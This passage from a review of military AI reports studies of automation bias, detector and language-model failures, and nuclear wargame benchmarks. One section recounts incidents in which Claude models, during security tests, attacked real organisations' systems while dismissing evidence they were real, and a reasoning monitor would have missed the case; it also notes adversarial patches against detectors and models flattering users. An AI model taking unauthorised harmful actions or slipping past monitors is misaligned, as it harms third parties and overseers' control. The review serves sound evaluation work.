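It also matters whether people defer to AI more when they are in a hurry. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, studied 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Playing drone operators, they had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 percent of those that clearly ruled it out, and 60 percent of those where a military gain had to be weighed against harm to civilians or infrastructure. The type of scenario was the only factor Salatino and colleagues report as affecting these choices.

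That is weak evidence that haste is harmless, because the number of attacks is a poor measure of deference. If the AI recommended attacking about as often as holding back, people could have followed it every time without changing the total. Salatino and colleagues don't report how often participants accepted wrong advice. They did find that participants felt less responsible, with average ratings on a scale from −100 to 100 falling from 75 to 69 when the AI gave advice, and from 73 to 71 under the shorter time limit. These changes are small, and they don't show that participants checked the advice less.

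In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert moved from the correct to the wrong side of a 25 percent cut-off that matters for genetic testing, after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates, or about 7 percent, both with the countdown and without it.

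The countdown did make these errors larger, with their average distance from the true value rising from 19 to 28 percentage points. It also moved the experts' estimates further towards the AI's number across all the images. With only 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in how often people were misled. Because nobody repeated the task without AI, some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates of the same image.

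Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people relied more on a face-recognition system when they had less time, but didn't accept significantly more of its errors. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 percent under high time pressure and by 31 percent under low pressure. The system made only two errors in each condition, too few to settle the matter.
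- Tatasciore and Loft (2024), whose work Salatino and colleagues summarise, had people assign unmanned vehicles to missions on an AI's advice. Participants noticed fewer of the AI's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.
- *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports no greater dependence on an automated aid under time pressure. The aid was right 85 percent of the time and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to lean on it. Earlier experiments with a more reliable aid and harsher time limits found that the aid made up for some of the accuracy that people lost by hurrying.
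- *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites work in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. Some people may use the extra time to take in the advice.

Severe time pressure probably makes people rely more on a good aid, which can be sensible. It is unclear whether it also makes them accept a larger share of the aid's errors, mainly because the studies contain so few errors. In all of the studies, extra time only let people look longer at the same material, but in a targeting cell an extra hour could be enough to get a new photograph of the target building.

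### Whether accurate systems make people careless

In Section 2's example, a better machine made a worse team because reviewers relaxed as the machine improved. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, offers some evidence that this happens. Across the experiments it covered, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The finding is narrower than that, because it compares steady accuracy with changing accuracy. An aid that regularly gets worse gives people both a reason to keep checking and practice at finding mistakes.

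*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compares a more reliable aid with a less reliable one. With the more reliable aid, people accepted correct advice more often and decided faster. They rejected wrong advice equally often from both, whereas earlier studies, according to the paper, had typically found people accepting more wrong advice from reliable aids.

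Reviewers will therefore probably relax somewhat, but they would have to miss twice the share of errors to cancel out a halved error rate. The review's finding that errors were "significantly more" common doesn't establish an effect that large, and the miss rate didn't change at all in the direct comparison. Better software could still lead to more mistakes, and a military should test for that in its own units, but for now there isn't enough evidence to expect it.

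### Advice from language models

The reasons and sources a language model gives could help people catch its mistakes, or could make those mistakes more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that looks up and cites medical texts, judged whether each citation supported the answer, and answered again.

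The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 65 percent of cases, but this rate varied widely with how physicians read the citations. Those who found no support for CORA's answer in the citations kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

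These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive citations at random, so wrong answers that seem well sourced may also be more plausible in other ways. But the physicians in the second group were misled even after looking at the evidence, perhaps because the machine had selected it. An analyst who checks a language model's targeting summary by opening the intercepts it cites would be doing much the same thing.

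In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on an AI's prediction when it came with a language model's explanation. Much of the increase was in cases where the prediction was wrong, and the explanations didn't make people more accurate overall.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult an AI while reasoning. According to Wharton (2026), the three experiments involved more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials. Faulty AI answers made people less accurate, yet using the AI raised their confidence even when they were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". It was more common among people who trusted AI and those who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking. Correct AI answers offset some of the effect of time pressure,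 but wrong ones made people do worse whether or not they were in a hurry.

Deferring to AI does less harm when models are more accurate, since there are fewer bad answers to follow. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial from this year, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

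### Why the rates differ so much

The rates vary partly because they are calculated in different ways. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted an AI's mistake, with harmful effect, in 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2 percent. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so this happened with 10 percent of its mistakes. The table shows both ways of counting.

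| Experiment | Misled, as a share of all AI-assisted decisions | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | 3.9% | 8.3% of wrong recommendations |
| Kahn and colleagues, civilians | 9.0% | 18.2% of wrong recommendations |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 0.2% | 10% of wrong recommendations |
| Chanda and colleagues | 2.3% | 35% of cases where the physician was right and the AI wrong |
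| Holbrook and colleagues | No figure | 58% and 67% of disagreements, whether the robot was right or wrong |

The first column depends heavily on how often the AI errs, so we can learn little about the people from it. The narrower counts are more informative, although they still differ from one another. In the most comparable counts, cadets abandoned correct answers after wrong advice about 11 percent of the time, by the rough estimate above, and civilians and physicians each did so about 35 percent of the time. People in the drone task deferred to the AI in around 60 percent of disagreements.

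One explanation is that people defer when they can no longer check the evidence. This fits the high rate in the drone task, where the symbols had vanished, and the lower rates in the aircraft task, where the picture contained enough information to determine the answer. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and Horowitz and Kahn's data allow a more direct test. In their harder rounds, some of which hid a feature completely, people changed their answers only about 3.5 percentage points more often than in the easier ones. Many participants couldn't identify the aircraft even when its features were visible, and the effect might have been larger among those who could.

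Seeing the evidence also doesn't ensure that people catch an AI's errors. Most people in the face-matching experiment failed to overturn the system's errors even under low time pressure. The physicians could see CORA's sources, and they were misled most often when those sources seemed to support its answer.

A better explanation is that people resist wrong advice when they have evidence of their own and the skill to read it. Cadets were better than civilians at identifying aircraft, and people with high practice scores changed their answers less. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. If this is right, showing an officer the software's image will do little good unless the officer can interpret it or has a second source to compare it with.

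### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Talbert proposes hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. In most of these experiments, participants similarly committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and many still deferred to it. They might have deferred more without that step, but few studies have tested this. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites one in which people under time pressure decided faster when the AI's advice came first, with similar accuracy. A unit that asks for an independent judgment first may therefore lose time without a clear gain.

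Holbrook and colleagues cite a more promising result from Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced over-trust with "cognitive forcing", meaning steps that make people think before they accept advice. For example, people might have to wait before the recommendation appears, or see it only if they ask. The task was planning healthy meals, however, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to targeting.

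Explanations of AI advice have a poor record of preventing misplaced trust. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing the basis for the advice didn't solve the problem. A 2025 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently.

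Telling people how well a system has performed in testing may help those who know how to use the information. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The matched civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate under both descriptions. In the nine-country survey, people with below-average trust in AI also paid little attention to the description.

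Slowing people down has a drawback. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated for longer were better at keeping a right answer against wrong advice, but they also rejected more good advice. Paying people and giving them feedback doesn't fully protect them from bad advice. Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them how they were doing, but faulty AI answers still made them less accurate. None of these experiments assigned training at random, so the idea that training explains the cadets' results remains untested.

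### Conditions that the experiments leave out

*Raising the Stakes* reports a trend toward people deferring more to a wrong AI when the stakes were higher, though one might expect them to take more care. The trend is uncertain. No lives were at risk in any of these tasks, and the stakes in an online task are a weak substitute for those of an air strike.

Participants also nearly always decided alone. A targeting cell has lawyers and intelligence officers who might object, which could help it catch more of the AI's errors. But a junior analyst may find it harder to reject a recommendation that a colonel is waiting to approve. Kahn and colleagues warn that standard procedures could instruct people to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory.

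The experiments also leave out fatigue. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes, while a reviewer in a war may work through hundreds of targets in a shift and again the next day. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists feel time pressure from the number of cases waiting, which a ten-second countdown may not reproduce. It may not reproduce the pressure of a queue of targets either.

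The experiments also make AI errors unusually common. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft and drone tasks. A fielded system should err far less often, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But experiments with realistic error rates yield few errors to study. The face-matching study had two per condition, and the lung trial needed more than 5,000 observations to produce 120.

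Finally, nearly all of this evidence concerns errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. To measure them, researchers would need the AI to leave out something important, such as a family beside a missile launcher, and see whether participants look for it unprompted.

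## Tests of the AI itself: how these systems fail

In most of the experiments on people, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong. But fielded systems' mistakes tend to cluster under certain conditions, and a reviewer who knows those conditions can spend more of the available time on cases where they apply.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) traces many of these mistakes to how developers build the systems. To train a model, developers adjust a mathematical function until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The function tends to work well on inputs that resemble the examples. It also produces an answer for inputs that resemble none of them, often with no sign that the answer is a guess.

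### Unfamiliar images

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of widely used image detectors, trained mostly on civilian pictures, under such a shift. The test set was 3,316 frames of new military footage, shot from the air in France and from the ground in Norway, partly in snow and rain. The best detector approached 30 percent in average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The score doesn't mean that it missed 70 percent of the objects.

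The detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, so one that confused buses with battle tanks could still have scored perfectly. The result is a reason not to rely on a detector's good performance on civilian images, but it isn't an estimate of how Maven performs, because an army would normally train its detectors on military images first. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results on images taken from the air but worsened them on images taken from the ground.

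Camouflage can make a detector less accurate even when a vehicle is in plain view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector to name 15 kinds of military vehicle from pictures without camouflage. It did much worse when they tested it on vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The vehicles were still easy to see, but the camouflage obscured details that distinguish one tracked vehicle from another.

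The researchers then used image-editing AI to add camouflage to the training pictures. On the same test pictures, this raised the score by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 points for netting, but only 4.4 points for multi-spectral covers. Much of the loss for foliage and netting had therefore come from gaps in the training, not from the details the camouflage hid. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used a similar remedy for detectors that perform worse in a new region with different roads, buildings and light. Artificial training images improved their scores by 4 to 23 percent.

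Such repairs depend on developers knowing what change to expect, and an enemy can choose one they didn't expect. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies attacks on cameras that watch for uncrewed boats. Its detectors find undisguised boats 91 to 96 percent of the time. The simulated attacker puts a patterned square on the hull to hide the boat or make it look like a harmless vessel. The researchers design the pattern using two detectors and test it on a third, which represents software the attacker has no copy of.

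One tested defence compares what a craft looks like with how it moves. A human reviewer could do the same, and take a second look at a "fishing boat" heading straight for a warship even if the camera software labels it with high confidence. Decoys exploit the same weakness in the opposite way, by presenting the features that a detector has learned to associate with a real target. A burnt-out tank may also keep enough of those features for software to nominate it as a target again.

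Small error rates also add up over a large search. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that is right about 95 percent of single pictures but needs up to 30 pictures to cover one item. The chance of at least one mistake per item is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5 percent

Software that searched an air base by checking 30 image tiles would face the same problem. The calculation assumes that errors in different tiles are independent. If one cause, such as low cloud, produces most of the errors, more searches will have none, but those that do have errors will have many.

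### Fluent false statements

Language models learn which words are likely to follow others, which measures plausibility rather than truth. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a model that received an altered version of a well-known riddle. The text said outright that a surgeon was a boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the right answer to the usual version.

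*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, describes something similar in wargames. In a set of Napoleonic games with AI players, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model with the same tendency might report that an enemy column is following its usual doctrine when the intercepts point to something else. Such reports would read well and be right often enough for staff to trust them.

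A model's forecast can also be wrong without any useful warning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and predict each other's next moves. In games without a deadline, the predictions were fairly good. On an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000, Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. But the predictions failed badly when an opponent changed its behaviour. On the final turn of one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would launch a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign.

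Expressions of doubt weren't a reliable guide either. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be giving too little weight to the risks of escalation, and on the same turn escalated to a strategic nuclear threat. Developers can attach better-calibrated confidence scores to a model's outputs, but Stadelmann and colleagues note that commercial systems often lack them.

### Different answers to the same question

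*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 9,514 questions about nuclear policy, asking each question five times. In the questions about escalation, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of these questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 11 percent, the same model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another. Two staff officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore give their commander opposite recommendations, each supported by the model's reasoning.

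A language model samples each word from several likely ones, so when two answers are almost equally likely, it may give either. The researchers used a setting that allows this variation, and they also shuffled the order of the options. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable, but it would only hide how close the choice was. Repeatable answers can also be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. Human planners disagree with each other too, and the study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show that the models were less consistent than a human staff would be.

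Asking the question in a different language can have a much larger effect. Touchent (2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a fictional crisis in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. When the two sides were evenly placed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a nuclear strike in 93 percent of English runs and 17 percent of Japanese runs.

In another scenario, where its side was already winning, the same model launched in 40 percent of English runs. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised this to 93 percent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent. The rest of the prompt stayed in English, so poor translation can't explain the gap. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language, so the effect is far from universal. But a military alliance that works in several languages couldn't assume that a test in English shows how a model will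 behave in the others.

### Agreement with the user

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People often like answers that agree with them, so this training can reward agreement. Suppose an analyst already suspects that a warehouse holds missiles and asks a model for the supporting evidence. The model returns a list, and the analyst treats it as a second opinion, although it mostly reflects how the analyst put the question. The analyst has then counted their own suspicion twice, which is the double counting of shared evidence described in Section 2. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots in a crisis, but they argue this without measuring it.

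Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the escalation scenarios saying that the state's survival was at risk and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models didn't change significantly. However, the pressure was brief and came from the text of a scenario, not from a superior officer arguing for a strike over a long conversation.

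The country the model was advising mattered more. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. They may have been following real differences in doctrine, since a quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. They may also have learned a stereotype from their training data. The study can't separate these explanations.

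### Language models as national leaders

Simulated crises became a common test of language models after 2024, when researchers ran a wargame with five models and found that all of them escalated in some form. According to a Stanford HAI policy brief, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 follow-up with 12 newer models. In work from 2026, the figures vary widely with the set-up.

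| Study | Models | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games between two nuclear powers, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Touchent | 9 | One final move, 30 runs per version | Launches in 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 multiple-choice answers, about half of the scenarios on escalation | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of escalation answers |
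| League and Dawson | Not stated | Three set-ups, a few runs each | Nuclear use only after one side received an explicit goal |

Payne's models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a list of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum.

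The 95 percent figure is the share of games in which either side used a tactical nuclear weapon at least once, and some games ran to 40 turns. It doesn't measure how likely a model is to recommend a nuclear strike when asked. Under the games' rules, accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and the opponent couldn't tell an accident from a deliberate attack. At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games, so the rules pushed towards escalation.

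Payne's finding about deadlines is more useful for deciding how to test these systems. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't separate the two effects. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have called GPT-5.2 restrained. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time frame. Payne also concludes that such simulations could become a powerful tool for studying crises once researchers know where the models reason like people and where they don't.

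League and Dawson doubt that the models themselves cause the escalation. In their first two set-ups, two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a list. They say they have too few runs to tell which difference from Payne's game mattered, and they propose a few hundred more on a single model.

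Jensen and colleagues' data partly support the worry about fixed lists of options. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of answers about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 of those arms control answers proposed cooperation with conditions, which the original options had left out.

GPT-5.2 appears in three of these studies, and its results also suggest that the set-up matters a great deal. In Touchent's study, it launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every scenario and language, but in Jensen and colleagues' study it chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. These results are too far apart for a single "escalation rate" to describe the model. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win, that a launch would guarantee victory and that the enemy couldn't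 retaliate. The prompt didn't mention civilians.

That is only partly reassuring, because commanders also give their staffs explicit goals and deadlines, so the conditions that led to escalation in these games aren't unusual. Nuclear threats were also far more common than nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study, making up 8 to 22 percent of escalation answers depending on the model. The researchers worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make them seem normal.

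Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that language models should be kept out of any wargame that informs planning or crisis response unless someone first makes an auditable case that using them is safe. In an open-ended game, a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what results, so a model's error can be mistaken for an event in the simulated world. Matlin would use these games to look for faults in AI advisers, not to draw lessons about war.

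### Mistaking a real setting for a simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the targets as part of a simulation.

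In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. The models had seen considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, but tended to explain it away in their reasoning. To study the most serious case, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, investigators restarted the model from points in the original record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

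Separate copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The outputs therefore contained the necessary information, but the task under way seems to have distorted how the model interpreted them. In another incident, the model realised its mistake and stopped at once, though in most reruns it carried on. A third model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target.

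These were cybersecurity tests without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. But a military user might well tell it to, and Claude has powered the language functions of Maven. The incidents show that a model can keep relying on a false premise in its instructions, such as "this is an exercise" or "the building is empty", despite considerable evidence against it, though they don't show how often a targeting tool would make a comparable mistake.

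Anthropic also tested whether automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. A model's explanation could similarly mislead an officer who reviews it without checking the underlying evidence.

### Where current systems do well

AI systems can fail in all of these ways and still outperform people. Stadelmann and colleagues, who focus on the failures, accept that AI beats human performance on many benchmarks. They worry that the remaining errors differ from human ones, so an experienced supervisor may not know where to look for them. The medical trials in Section 3 also show how good the systems can be. Reading tissue samples is somewhat like reading satellite images, except that an enemy may camouflage what analysts are looking for.

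AI can help with some jobs that are too big for people to do alone. Analysts can look at very little of each day's satellite imagery, so even a detector that misses a lot will find things that nobody would otherwise have seen. AI has also long been good at planning. Stadelmann and colleagues cite a claim that the software used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War repaid 30 years of American military investment in AI within months.

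Error rates can also fall quickly once developers know what to fix. Stein and colleagues' detector regained 20 points on foliage without new photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models since the Claude 4 series. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30 percent to real settings.

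Rapid improvement also makes test results go out of date. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they tested. League and Dawson want researchers to use one fixed version of a model throughout a study, because suppliers may change the model midway.

### What public tests can say about classified systems

A test outside the military can show that a kind of failure exists and what triggers it, but not the error rate of a classified system, because that system may have different training data, instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that any system configured with its own data and tools may behave differently from the base models they tested and needs its own evaluation.

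The fielded system could perform better or worse. Armed forces can train detectors on their own images of enemy vehicles, which civilian developers lack. But *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that military image data are of lower quality and cover far fewer environments, which makes it harder to find where a model fails. Secrecy can also delay access to better models. League and Dawson note that running classified wargames on locally stored models solves some security problems but rules out the most advanced commercial models.

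Secret data do have a clear advantage for testing, because public models cannot have trained on them. Only members of the project had Liezenga and colleagues' footage, for example, while a high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect images the model has already seen. A military can also photograph its own vehicles under smoke, netting and snow and measure how performance declines as more of the vehicle is hidden. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) criticizes tests for often reporting accuracy only at fixed levels of obstruction, which gives little information about that decline.

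Public work on language models is most useful as a guide to what the classified tests should include. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), a summary by Scale AI, which built the nuclear benchmark with CSIS, recommends repeating every question, shuffling the options and varying the country and the framing. It adds that meeting these standards wouldn't by itself show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions. Even a tester with full access would face two further problems. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and some decisions have no correct answers to check against. A military can send someone to check whether a detector was right about a truck, but there is no record, secret or public, of how leaders decide during a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

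## What people understand about AI failure, and how AI shapes values

An analyst who knows that a detector does badly on vehicles under netting, or that a language model may give opposite answers to the same question, knows which outputs to check. Researchers have surveyed the public, cadets and senior officers about AI, but they mostly asked about technical terms, general attitudes and trust, so the results are only indirect evidence of how many people understand these failures.

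### Quizzes and opinion questions

Horowitz and Kahn followed the aircraft experiments in Section 3 with a two-question quiz. Only 25 of their 9,000 participants, or 0.3 percent, answered both questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues later gave the quiz to 236 West Point cadets, and 33 of them, or 14 percent, got both right.

Both questions tested knowledge of AI terms rather than of how AI fails. One asked people to select all the correct statements from a list of three, including "Machine learning is a type of artificial intelligence". The other asked what types of AI there are, and the best available answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, which are three ways of training a model. Someone could know these terms and still not know that a detector may get worse in snow, which an experienced operator could know without having learned the terms. The second question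 might even confuse an expert, because its answer lists types of machine learning rather than of AI.

The format also made full marks unlikely. If people had to tick all three statements, someone answering at random would get both questions right about 3 percent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the public did. The comparison also favored the cadets, because the 9,000 included adults of every age and level of education. A fairer comparison is with the 702 civilians whom Kahn and colleagues matched to the cadets. On average, the cadets scored 0.53 out of 1 for knowledge, and these civilians scored 0.27.

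The same surveys included the statement that AI is, "on balance, more accurate than humans". More of the 702 civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. The statement doesn't name a task, so there is no right answer. The responses measure how good people expect an AI to be before they know anything about the particular system, and the cadets were clearly more cautious.

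The cadets weren't hostile to AI, though. They were more likely than the civilians to find it exciting and more likely to find it dangerous, but much less likely to find it "sinister". On an index that combined seven such statements, they trusted AI slightly more than the civilians did (0.61 against 0.59). An army that tracked only this index would miss the cadets' doubts about its accuracy.

### What senior officers trust

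Senior officers help decide which systems a force adopts and how units use them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, including the AI's precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians killed.

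On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the highest level of civilian deaths lowered officers' trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control, and the highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with the lowest. International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Lushenko concludes that officers remain sceptical of AI, but their ratings averaged about 0.65, above the midpoint, so "mildly trusting" might describe them better.

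The descriptions presented the AI's precision as a fact. In a real command, an officer would have to ask where the developers measured it and whether conditions have changed. One respondent wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable. By the formula in Section 2, software that correctly classifies 95 percent of combatants and 95 percent of civilians would still flag about five civilians for every combatant in a population where 1 percent are combatants. One comment is weak evidence about officers as a group, but a survey could easily ask them to work out an example like this.

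Trust is also a poor guide to what officers will do. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them.

### Whether knowledge leads to better use

In the nine-country survey, the share of answers that people changed after AI advice rose and then fell as quiz scores increased. The pattern was similar for overall background in AI. The share peaked at 25 percent across quiz scores and at 29 percent across levels of familiarity with AI, meaning how much exposure people had to it. People who have heard a fair amount about AI may therefore be easier to sway than people who understand it, although not every change was a mistake.

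Kahn and colleagues' smaller study doesn't support the link. In their model of 870 trials with wrong advice, being a cadet was the only factor that predicted who followed the advice, while background in AI, attitudes towards it and practice scores did not. The result for practice scores counts against Section 3's suggestion that skill at the task protects people. However, the cadets had more AI background and better practice scores, so the model can't easily separate these advantages from the rest of a West Point education.

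A simple way to teach people about AI failure is to warn them that the AI may be wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave this warning to 81 Australian trainee officers in 2024. The trainees watched video clips through the sight of a remote weapon and decided whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops. In some clips, labels like those of an AI detector named the objects on the screen, sometimes wrongly. The labels, correct or not, made no significant difference to their decisions.

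The trainees seem to have avoided automation bias by ignoring the labels, even though they needed help. In clips where the person carried either a rifle or a camera, they made the right decision over 90 percent of the time when it was a rifle but only about 30 percent of the time when it was a camera. These figures are for the sharper footage and rely on the usual reading of the published coefficients. Correct labels could have prevented many of the mistaken shots. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning may have led people to discount the labels altogether, and that people simply prefer what they see for themselves. The study is too small to rule out a modest effect of the labels.

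A larger experiment also found too little reliance on AI. *Black Box Warfare*, summarised in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations are worth following, and in the medical studies in Section 3, the evidence an AI cited sometimes made its wrong answers more convincing.

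The Israeli result is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that soldiers generally accept whatever the software recommends. But it comes from an experiment, and people who know that researchers are watching may take more care than they would late in a long shift. Together with the Australian result, it suggests that a general warning about AI isn't enough. Soldiers need to know when a particular system fails, so that they can reject its wrong outputs without rejecting its right ones.

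### Moral choices in the settings

Software can also affect which errors a unit considers acceptable. A system that scores people as possible combatants needs a threshold above which it nominates them as targets. Whoever chooses the threshold is also deciding how bad it is to attack a civilian compared with letting a combatant go. If attacking a civilian is k times as bad, an attack is worthwhile only when the probability that the person is a combatant is higher than:

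threshold = k / (k + 1)

A 90 percent threshold corresponds to a k of 9, and a 99 percent threshold to a k of 99. This calculation leaves out much, such as harm to bystanders, but it shows that setting the threshold involves a moral judgment, even though it looks technical.

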